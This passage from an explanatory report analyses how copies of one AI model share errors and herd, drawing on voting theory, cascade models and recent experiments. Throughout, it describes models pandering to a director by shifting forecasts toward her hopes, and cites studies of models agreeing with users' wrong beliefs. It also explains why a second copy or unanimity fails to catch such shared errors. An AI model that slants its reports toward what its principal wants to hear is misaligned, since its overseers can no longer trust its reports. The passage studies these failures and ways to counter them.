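For agents who are right 80% of the time, the cutoff is about 0.84. At a correlation of 0.6, the majority of an unlimited committee is wrong when W exceeds 0.84/0.775, or about 1.09, which happens 14% of the time. Adding members therefore can't reduce the error rate from 20% to below 14%. This floor is about 3% at a correlation of 0.2 and 19% at 0.9. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single member.

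Changing the voting rule can't remove the error floor. A director who required approval from two thirds of the agents would accept fewer bad plans but reject more good ones. Li and Hai prove that as long as votes correlate on both good and bad proposals, some error remains under any rule that uses only the votes.

The 0.6 here is a correlation between hidden scores, not between observed mistakes. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their scores correlate at 0.6, they are both wrong on about 10% of questions, compared with 4% if they were independent. Their observed mistakes correlate at only about 0.37, so using an observed correlation in the formula for the floor will underestimate the remaining error.

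### When more votes make the majority worse

The floor in these examples applies to voters who are usually right. Pandering can make them right less than half the time on questions where the superior's hopes are misplaced, and extra votes then make the group less accurate.

Suppose the sales director wants to hire, and hiring pays off only if sales exceed 86.75. The evidence supports a forecast of 85, so the right vote is no. Each copy votes yes if its own forecast is above 86.75. Suppose also that the noise in the forecasts is 5 and independent across copies. With no pandering, the forecasts average 85, each copy votes correctly 64% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 copies is right more than 99% of the time. With a pull of 0.2, the forecasts average 88, each copy votes correctly only 40% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

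A three-point shift has turned a nearly certain right answer into a nearly certain wrong one. Averaging removed the noise, as it should, but that noise had given each copy its 40% chance of being right.

A department can suffer from this even if its copies are right in most decisions. If the director hopes for the right answer in 70% of decisions, and each copy is right 90% of the time in those and 40% of the time in the rest, then a single copy is right in 75% of all decisions. A majority of 101 copies is almost always right when she hopes for the right answer and almost never right when she doesn't. The majority is therefore right in about 71% of all decisions, so she would do better to ask one copy.

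Majority votes among copies also go wrong without pandering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Bahuguna in which two models each answered very hard science questions many times. Majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

A human staff with the same average pull of 0.2 would probably not do better on the hiring question. With the spread of pulls assumed earlier, a randomly chosen person votes wrongly about 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 independent people is wrong about 93% of the time. For copies, the result depends on which model the company picked. About 61% of possible models have a pull above about 0.12, which is enough to produce a wrong majority. Averaged over the models the company might have picked, a department of copies does better than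 the human staff here.

This reverses the ranking from the squared-error calculation because correlation makes any committee behave more like a single member. That is a disadvantage when the typical member is right, since independent votes would make the committee more accurate than its members, but an advantage when the typical member is wrong, since independent votes would make it less accurate.

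### Disagreement as a warning

A director also learns something from how much her subordinates disagree. In a human department, forecasts spread out for two reasons: individual noise, and differences in how strongly people lean toward the wish. The standard deviation of their reports is

√((w − θ)²τ² + σ²)

In the sales example, the standard deviation of people's reports is 5 when the director hopes for what the evidence supports, 6.7 when she hopes for 15 points more, and 13 when she hopes for 40 points more. Only the people who pander shift their reports toward her hopes, so the disagreement grows as her hopes get further from the evidence. The standard deviation of copies' reports is 5 in all three cases because they all shift together.

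Copies can therefore look more reliable than they are. A director who treats 25 reports as independent would divide their standard deviation by 5 to estimate the error of the average. With a gap of 15, she would estimate an error of 1.3 points for the human staff and 1.0 for the copies. The actual errors are 3.3 and 5.5 points.

Votes have a similar weakness. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) examine how an adviser panel's vote looks to someone who doesn't know the answer. A split of 61 to 40 is equally likely whether each voter is right 60% of the time or 40% of the time, so that person can't tell from the split whether the voters are right less than half the time. If they are, adding more voters makes the wrong side win more reliably.

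Sasahara and colleagues also show that if a panel splits much less often than independence predicts, after adjusting for how easy the questions are and how able the advisers are, its members probably share errors. They call this shortfall a "dissent deficit". In a panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A dissent deficit can emerge only over many questions, so it won't help a director who has to decide on one hiring plan today.

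Asking a second copy to check the first runs into the same difficulty. For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an observed error correlation ρ, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap completely. Two copies that are each wrong 20% of the time, with an observed correlation of 0.37 between their errors, are both wrong about 10% of the time. The second copy then objects to only about half of the first copy's errors, while an independent checker with the same error rate would object to four fifths.

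Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This test would often miss pandering, because a copy that leans toward the director's hope can accept "sales will exceed 86.75" and reject "sales will not exceed 86.75" without contradicting itself.

### When everyone agrees

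Even a unanimous vote gives a superior much less assurance when the voters share errors. Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although they came from seven model families. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

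Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* that, beyond a certain point, more agreement can be a reason for less confidence. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that a copy normally approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. But in 5% of cases, the director's wording reveals her hopes, and every copy approves. If one copy approves a proposal, there is a 77% chance that it is good. If three copies approve unanimously, the chance rises to 90%. With ten unanimous approvals it falls to 75%, and with twenty to 55%. Twenty copies that didn't know the director's hopes would very rarely all approve even a good proposal, so their unanimity mostly indicates that her wording revealed them.

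Li and Hai reach a related conclusion for committees whose errors correlate more strongly on bad proposals than on good ones. When such a committee is very large, the best rule can be to reject a proposal that nearly everyone approves. Pandering could cause errors to correlate this way if copies judge good proposals on their varied merits but approve bad ones for the same reason, namely that the superior wants them.

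When honest mistakes scatter across different answers, as they often do, none of them wins a convincing majority. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement can be high and wrong only when a single wrong answer attracts most of the votes. The answer a superior has said she hopes for is a natural candidate. If ten copies misread a contract in ten different ways, their disagreement will alert her to a problem, but she will get no such warning if they all lean toward the figure she mentioned.

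A model can also settle on one wrong answer without a hint from anyone. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones get many more of these questions right, so that figure shouldn't be applied to them.

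Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Each size used the same weights in both modes. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Problems that the model got right less than half the time became 2.7 times less common with reasoning on. A superior with reasoning copies will therefore see fewer errors, but she will have less disagreement among the copies to help her notice the ones that remain.

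She may get a better warning from a different model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, how improbable an answer was under a second model indicated errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. But Gorbett and colleagues found that although pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, the two models accepted the same false claims almost as often as before. Neither experiment included a superior with a preferred answer, and if both models have been trained into favoring the answers people want, her hopes would bias them in the same direction.

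## How similar the errors of copies are

How much a director gains by asking more copies depends on how strongly the copies' errors correlate. The examples so far have assumed a figure for this correlation, but several experiments in 2026 measured it. On factual tasks, copies of one model make nearly the same mistakes, and models from different companies also share many mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this for pandering.

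### Repeated votes from one model

Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 proposals with known correct answers. The models checked claims against a passage of evidence, looked for planted arithmetic errors in worked solutions, reviewed short programs for bugs, and tried to tell true answers from popular misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each proposal, once with random sampling off and three times with it on, for a total of 174,384 votes.

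Across models and tasks, the latent correlation between the errors of two samples from one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three samples lowered the average loss, a weighted sum of the two error rates, by only 0.001.

A latent correlation is a correlation between hidden scores, like those in the error-floor calculation, rather than between votes. Li and Hai could see only the votes, so they counted how often two samples were both wrong and calculated how strongly the scores would have to correlate to produce that count.

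The effective-number formula needs the correlation between observed mistakes, scored as 1 or 0, rather than the latent one, because the formula describes an average of those scores. In the earlier example, a latent correlation of 0.6 meant an observed one of 0.37. Putting 0.6 into the formula would make 100 votes equivalent to 1.7 independent ones instead of about 2.7. Kohli used observed mistakes, which had an average correlation of 0.391 among his nine judges, and found that the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

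The median of 1.00 needs the same care, because copies can reach this maximum estimate without making identical errors. Suppose one copy is wrong on 40 of 200 proposals, and another is wrong on 20 of those 40 and no others. The estimated latent correlation is 1, since the second copy is never wrong when the first is right. Yet the copies disagree on 20 proposals, and the observed correlation between their errors is 0.67.

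The voting conditions also left copies little room to differ, because the models answered in a single word without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let five models reason step by step about some of the factual claims, the latent correlation between samples of one model fell to 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.98. That figure is more relevant to agents that work through a task, although it comes from few models and one task. The drop doesn't contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, because Althoubi compared the content of wrong answers, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

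### Copies as teammates and as estimators

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* measured shared errors in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on each other's hints. Each of four players secretly followed one of two conventions for giving and reading hints. Five language models read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and judged which convention each player used. The team can often recover if one of a player's three teammates identifies that player's convention correctly, but it is likely to struggle if all three are wrong.

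For players who had received a hint, the only evidence about their convention, the error rate was 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. If errors were independent, three copies would all be wrong 3.4% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. The actual rates were 16% and 9%.

The paper uses this to calculate its own version of the effective number, which is how many independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, would all be wrong at once as often as the copies are. If e is the error rate of one copy and J is the rate at which all the copies are wrong at once, the effective number is ln J / ln e. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11. When one sample from Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three samples did too in 78% of cases.

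The more accurate model was therefore a better observer but gained less from extra copies. More reasoning didn't change this. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) but was no more accurate on these players, and three copies of it were worth 1.10 observers.

Forecasts are numbers, so the closest match to the sales example is the estimation study by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Fifteen open models answered 529 questions requiring a rough calculation, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The models gave 2.51 million answers before any contact between agents, or about 350 per model and question. The errors of two answers from the same model, measured in powers of ten, had a correlation of 0.906. The formula can use this figure directly because it is a correlation between the quantities being averaged. It makes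 30 copies equivalent to 1.10 independent estimators. If the copies had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging them would have cut the error of a single copy by 74 to 79%, instead of the 1.7% mentioned earlier.

These models had between 3 and 72 billion weights and answered with their extended reasoning modes off, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading models. The result also varied by task. On a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, one model's teams did reduce its error by 22%.

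### Hard questions or common weights?

Voters' errors can correlate even without common training, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose nobody misses the easy half of the questions, and each voter independently misses 40% of the rest. Each voter is wrong on 20% of all questions. Any two voters are both wrong on 8%, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all questions, and their errors correlate at 0.25.

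Replacing some copies with another model or a person should help if the copies fail together because they share the same weights, but it won't help much if they fail together because the question is hard. One way to separate these causes is to compare copies of one model with different models on the same questions.

| Task and measure | Copies of one model | Different models |
| --- | --- | --- |
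| One-word votes on four screening tasks, latent correlation | 0.84 (mean) | about 0.6 |
| Fact checks after reasoning, latent correlation | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Rough numerical estimates, error correlation | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Hanabi, independent observers that a team of three is worth | 1.11 to 1.64 | 1.48 to 1.63 |

In the first three rows, much of the correlation between copies also appears between different models. The remainder, 0.24 to 0.42, roughly measures how much correlation shared weights add.

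*Smart Alone, Blind Together* separates the effect of difficulty more carefully, using a statistical model in which the chance of an error depends only on the difficulty of a player and the accuracy of a language model. Difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, which accounts for most of the excess. The remaining excess was larger for more accurate models. The two weakest models made no more joint errors than difficulty predicted, while Opus 5.5 made 66% more.

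Kohli seems to reach the opposite conclusion. His panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, whereas the Hanabi paper inferred it from the language models' failures. If people find a question easy but every model gets it wrong, Kohli's method counts a shared error and the Hanabi paper's counts a hard question. There may be many such questions, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The 0.6 between different models therefore doesn't measure difficulty alone.

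In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gives each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement seen in the remaining runs, so the copies behaved like separate draws from one set of preferences. Their shared preference for certain wrong answers could come from training or from a trap in the question, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know which.

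The Hanabi games do show one clear sign of shared weights. When a player had received no hint, the transcript contained no evidence about whether that player was using convention A or B, yet Opus 5.5 guessed A 89% of the time. A was listed first, and when the experimenters swapped the two conventions' definitions, the models mostly kept guessing the same label. A superior who saw such agreement would have no way of knowing that it wasn't based on evidence.

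Human errors cluster too. The same paper examined data on people who labeled photographs, judged emotions in video clips, or forecast world events. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent in the photograph data, and 2.7 times as often in each of the other two datasets. Forecasters with the same training shared no extra errors, but pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Kohli put the effective number for human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8, against 2.2 to 2.5 for his models. Part of that advantage arises because he took the annotators' majority view as the right answer, so most of them could never be wrong together.

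### What restores variety

The simplest way to make copies differ is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the error of the team's average changed by about 1% at most.

This is what the report equation predicts, since temperature adds individual noise and leaves the shared bias in place. A higher temperature can also make the effective number misleading. In the sales example, 25 copies were equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. If a higher temperature doubled the standard deviation of the noise to 10, the correlation would fall from 0.45 to 0.17 and the effective number would rise to 5. But the forecast would get worse, because the variance of the average would rise from 21.25 to 24.25. A company that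 tries to make its copies more diverse should check that the combined answer improves, not only that the copies disagree more.

Giving copies different roles makes their errors somewhat less similar, but the effect is uneven. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, and had them judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, the correlation between the observed errors of the advocate and the expert ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The skeptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at 0.98 on one dataset, but only 0.29 on a set of Wikipedia claims and 0.38 on a set of scientific claims. The copies also exchanged arguments, which may have made their errors more similar.

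The panel gained nothing measurable from its skeptic on those two datasets. It was 2 points less accurate than a single GPT-5 mini on the Wikipedia claims (within the margin of error) and 4.4 points less accurate on the scientific ones. The single judge was a different model, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of using a panel. One reason for the lack of gain is that the voting rule let the advocate and the expert outvote the skeptic. Another is that a skeptic who rejects more claims makes different mistakes from an advocate who accepts more, but has no extra knowledge to contribute. When Ji tried eight sets of role prompts on 120 new examples, 49 were misjudged under every set.

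A prompt that pushes one copy toward answering no may offset some pandering if the director hopes for a yes, but it would add to the pandering if she hopes for a no.

Giving copies different evidence adds information, which changing their roles can't do. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a test of this kind on medical questions. After several assistants had agreed on an answer, the system searched for evidence against it and asked them again. They abandoned 14.0 to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of right ones. Telling them to reconsider without new evidence changed no answers.

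Even so, the new answer isn't always the one to use. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unanimous answers are right. At the midpoints of those ranges, the assistants would abandon about 20 wrong answers and 40 right ones. It would be better to have a person check whenever the assistants abandon an answer, since a third of the abandoned answers would have been wrong, compared with a tenth of all answers.

Giving the copies different evidence also doesn't stop them from shifting their answers toward what the director hopes for. If their files support 85 on average, she hopes for 100, and each copy moves its answer 0.2 of the way toward her hope, their answers still average 88. Using different files does make that average better informed, because the errors in the files partly cancel.

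### Mixing models

The most direct remedy is to mix different models, since their weights differ, but older evidence on this was already discouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

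The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people as well as models often pick one wrong option more than the others. That doesn't as easily explain why agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between accurate models even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and other shared features. Buying from several vendors may therefore bring less variety as their models improve.

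Li and Hai found a similar result among eight newer models from eight companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. On popular misconceptions, the models' latent correlation was 0.78 when they answered immediately and 0.76 when they reasoned first. The 0.6 in the table comes from smaller open models. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Li and Hai found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families after adjusting for ability and task.

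Mixing models from different companies still helps a little. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three such models the same search results and asked how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. The paper sets two of those aside and traces the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied.

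The stronger objection to mixing models is that it brings in weaker ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and got 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model had on average. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel of nine was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member alone was right 84.2% of the time.

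Mixing models can also increase pandering. In Botas and colleagues' table, the six models score between 17 and 70 under instructions. A department split evenly among them would average about 37, roughly double the score of a department that used only one of the three best. Mixing models protects a company that can't tell which ones pander, but a company that has tested them would usually do better to use only the one that panders least.

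### The missing measurement

All these correlations concern factual errors made when no superior had said what they hoped to hear. Other experiments do vary what the user wants to hear, and they suggest that different models tend to shift in the same direction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that every model it tested was most accurate when the user stated a correct opinion and least accurate when the user stated an incorrect one. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), all seven models judged a person's conduct more leniently when talking to that person. The size of the shift varied more. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong belief between 47% and 95% of the time.

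These results are averages for each model, which can hide what a director most needs to know, whether copies make the same errors. Huang and Zhang (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They had eleven leading models judge 240 short moral stories, then replayed each exchange many times, with and without a line in which the user stated the opposite opinion. The line made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often. This could mean that every copy gives way on the same quarter of the stories, or that a quarter of the copies give way on every story. A majority vote would fail on a quarter of the stories in the first case, however many copies voted, but on none in the second.

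The first description fits better when the model is already undecided. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's earlier answers had been most divided, the user's opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 percentage points, so nearly all the copies must have moved together. On stories where all 21 earlier answers had agreed, the average effect was 17.5 points, which is consistent with either description. Huang and Zhang also found that the models most easily moved by a stated opinion were not the ones most easily moved by a bare challenge. Two models that look independent under one kind of pressure might therefore fail together under another.

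No published study appears to vary a superior's stated hope and measure whether copies of one model, or different models, shift together on the same questions. The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could apply the earlier test for pandering, in which only the director's stated hope changes, to perhaps a hundred forecasting cases with known outcomes. They would use several models, and in each case some copies of each model would read that the director hopes for a high figure, some that she hopes for a low one, and some nothing about her hopes. The instructions should also state that she hasn't seen the files, so that her hope is not evidence about the outcome.

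In the sales example, a pull of 0.2 would give an average of 88 when she hopes for 100 and 82 when she hopes for 70. With individual noise of 5 and 25 copies in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the 6-point shift would be easy to detect in a single case.

The spread of reports within each group would then show whether copies shift together. If every copy shifts toward the director's hope by the same amount, the distribution moves but keeps its width, and if only some copies shift, it widens or splits in two. Comparing the shifts case by case would show whether different models shift on the same questions. If they do, a department that mixes models would lose its variety of answers on the questions where the director has strong hopes. Human analysts could serve as a comparison group if each saw a given case with only one version of the director's hope.

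## Herding and cascades among copies

Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. In a department they may also read each other's reports, which gives them another reason to agree. A copy that sees nine approvals before it reviews a hiring plan may approve the plan because of them, and the director then learns less from the tenth approval than she thinks.

### Three reasons for agreement

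Suppose ten subordinates review the plan in turn and all approve it. The later ones may have thought that so many colleagues were unlikely to be wrong. They may have been protecting their reputations, since a lone objector who turns out to be wrong looks incompetent. Or a shared cause, such as a misleading file that all ten read, may have led each of them to approve whatever the others did.

Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, reserve "herding" for similar behavior that arises from interaction. They exclude clustering, in which a common outside factor influences each person separately. Devenow and Welch (1996) likewise warn that many investors may buy the same "hot" stocks only because they all received the same information. Shared weights are such a common factor, so two copies that make the same error in separate conversations are clustering,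 not herding.

If the director collects the ten reviews separately, her subordinates can't learn from each other or follow the majority to avoid standing out, but a shared cause will still affect them just as much.

### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how rational people can end up ignoring their own evidence. In terms of the hiring example, the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewers approve or reject it in a fixed order. Each has read one private file, which points to the right answer with probability p. Reviewers see the earlier decisions but not the files behind them, and they toss a coin if both answers seem equally likely.

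Let p be 0.7. The first reviewer follows her file, so her decision reveals its content. If the second reviewer's file supports her decision, he makes the same one. If it contradicts her decision, the two files cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two reviewers have both approved the plan, and the third reviewer's file is against it. Her file cancels the first approval, because the two files are equally reliable. That leaves the second approval, which is weak evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After a first approval, the second reviewer approves a good plan with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. The odds that the plan is good are therefore 0.85 to 0.65, a probability of about 57%, and the third reviewer should approve it despite her file.

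She would also have approved if her file had favored the plan, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her approval. He faces the same choice she did, and so does the hundredth reviewer. This is a cascade, in which each newcomer rationally ignores private evidence because the earlier choices outweigh it.

Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has started after two reviewers is p(1 − p), or 21%, and after ten reviewers it is 0.04%. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on the right answer is

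p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.7, this is 75%, only slightly better than a single reviewer's 70%. If 101 reviewers voted without seeing each other's decisions, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

### Where independence enters

The third reviewer let her file cancel the first reviewer's because she treated the two as separate evidence. The model assumes the files are independent for any given plan, so one misleading file doesn't make another more likely to mislead.

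Copies that all read the same file in the same way violate this assumption. The second copy learns nothing new from the first copy's approval. A hundred copies will give the same answer even if none of them sees the others' answers, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the director learns no more from a hundred copies than from one. This is not a cascade, because no copy has any private information to suppress.

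If each copy has a different file, a cascade can form among copies as it does among people. Contact between them is then harmful, because their files together could have settled the question. Many cases will fall between having different evidence and having the same evidence, because copies may read even the same file slightly differently. Separate votes would then correct some misreadings.

Pandering can make voting in turn more accurate than voting separately. In the earlier hiring example, copies with a pull of 0.2 each voted correctly 40% of the time, and a majority of 101 separate votes was right only about 2% of the time. If those copies voted in turn and trusted each other's judgment, the formula gives a 37% chance of settling on the right answer. Without pandering, each copy was right 64% of the time, and voting in turn would raise that only to 68%, compared with more than 99% for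 separate votes. In both cases, the cascade makes a large department about as accurate as a very small one, as correlated errors do.

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can break it. If the director circulates one extra file of the same quality after two approvals, and it is against the plan, the next reviewer will go back to following her own file. Bikhchandani and colleagues also compare this model with one in which people see their predecessors' evidence as well as their decisions. In the second model, a long enough run of contrary evidence always changes the group's decision. A company can apply this to copies by having each one pass on its source material along with its verdict.

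### Agreement as a sign of ability

A subordinate may also imitate a colleague to look competent. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) study managers who care about their reputation in the labor market. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, but doesn't know which. An able manager receives an informative signal about the investment, and one who isn't able receives noise. Employers see both decisions and the outcome, then revise their opinion of each manager.

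Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, because the same unforeseeable events mislead them. Agreement between two managers therefore suggests that both are able, and disagreement suggests that at least one is not.

For example, suppose that each manager has a 50% chance of being able, and that the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Two able managers always receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while a manager who isn't able receives the result of a coin toss. The second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision. If the market assumed that the second manager's decision followed his own signal, contradicting his colleague would lower the expected probability that he is able to 33%, and copying would raise it to about 56%.

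He therefore copies his colleague. The market expects this and gives him no credit for agreeing, so his reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. Copying is attractive partly because it spreads the blame for failure. If the market took the managers' choices at face value, as before, it would rate a manager's ability at 13% if he failed alone but at 46% if he failed alongside his colleague.

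Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able managers' errors to correlate. Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved in a comment, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, that it doesn't. The original model assumed that a signal alone reveals nothing about the ability of the manager who receives it, which in the example means even odds that the investment is good. If all signals are independent and the odds are exactly even, the second manager expects a reputation of about 45% whether he copies or contradicts the first, so he may as well be honest.

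A small change in the odds upsets this balance. If the investment is good with probability 55%, he expects 47% from copying and 43% from contradicting. His signal and his colleague's cancel out, so the investment is still more likely to be good than bad, and he looks more able if he turns out to have been right. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in a long sequence of managers, such herding eventually arises whatever the starting odds. Correlation strengthens the motive to herd, and in some other settings herding requires it, for example when managers have a moderately good idea of their own ability.

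### Why agreement between copies deserves no credit

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, agreement makes managers look more able because those who aren't able agree only by chance. In the example, if two honest managers agreed, the probability that each is able would rise from 50% to 60% before the outcome is known.

Two copies of one model have the same weights and the same ability, so a director can expect them to agree. Copies of a poor model can agree as often as copies of a good one. Suppose the director thinks that a model is equally likely to be good or poor, and that two copies would agree 95% of the time in either case. When they agree, the probability that the model is good remains 50%. If copies of a poor model agreed only 80% of the time, agreement would raise that probability to 54%.

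A director also has no reason to think less of a copy that contradicts another, since the likely explanation is a different file, a different instruction or random sampling. A copy has no career to protect, but a company could recreate the motive to protect a reputation by giving more weight to agents that usually side with the majority, or by replacing the ones that don't. A director may also mistakenly give agents credit for agreeing if two suppliers sell them to her without telling her that both run on the same model.

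### An experiment with parallel worlds

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies herd when they see each other's choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". In some worlds, participants could see how often others had downloaded each song.

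Hashemi and colleagues gave agents 48 newly generated songs that had titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favorite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. Every population consisted of copies of a single model. Each of the 13 models had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who could not see each other's choices, and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. The eight weak-influence worlds displayed the running count of recommendations, and the eight strong-influence worlds also listed the most recommended songs first. In total, 168,480 agents took part.

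The researchers measured how far each influenced world departed from the independent one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced world, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. The average divergence was about nine times the figure for people in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times under strong influence.

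This measure grows faster than the shift in song shares, so these ratios don't mean that the shares moved nine or four times as far. Suppose there are only two songs, and each gets half the recommendations in the independent world. A shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.193. The second divergence is almost ten times the first, although the shares moved only three times as far.

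In the independent world, copies couldn't see each other's choices. When Hashemi and colleagues split that world into random halves, each song had nearly the same share in both. When copies could see the counts, worlds with the same model and songs developed different favorites. In a company with eight departments of copies, contact within each department could therefore make its members more alike while making the departments differ from one another.

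The early choices mattered most. The table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlated with its share among the first 30 agents in the same world and with its share in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
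| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

People's choices also drifted back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices showed no such consistent drift, though they might have in a longer experiment.

Reasoning models did much better than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to herd less. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all 13 models tested, so they may herd less still. However, the models that resisted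 herding more didn't reliably correct a bad start.

However, reasoning models were more uniform to begin with. Without influence, they averaged 0.53 on a scale where 0 means all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean a few songs dominate. The other models averaged 0.40 and people averaged 0.19. Strong influence raised the averages to 0.72 for reasoning models and 0.84 for the other models. Agreement among better models may therefore come less from herding and more from shared tastes.

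The comparison with people is approximate. Music Lab participants listened to different songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the weak-influence condition, they saw a grid, while the models saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures only as a qualitative benchmark. When they let agents sample 12 songs instead of four, the models herded less, but the main pattern remained.

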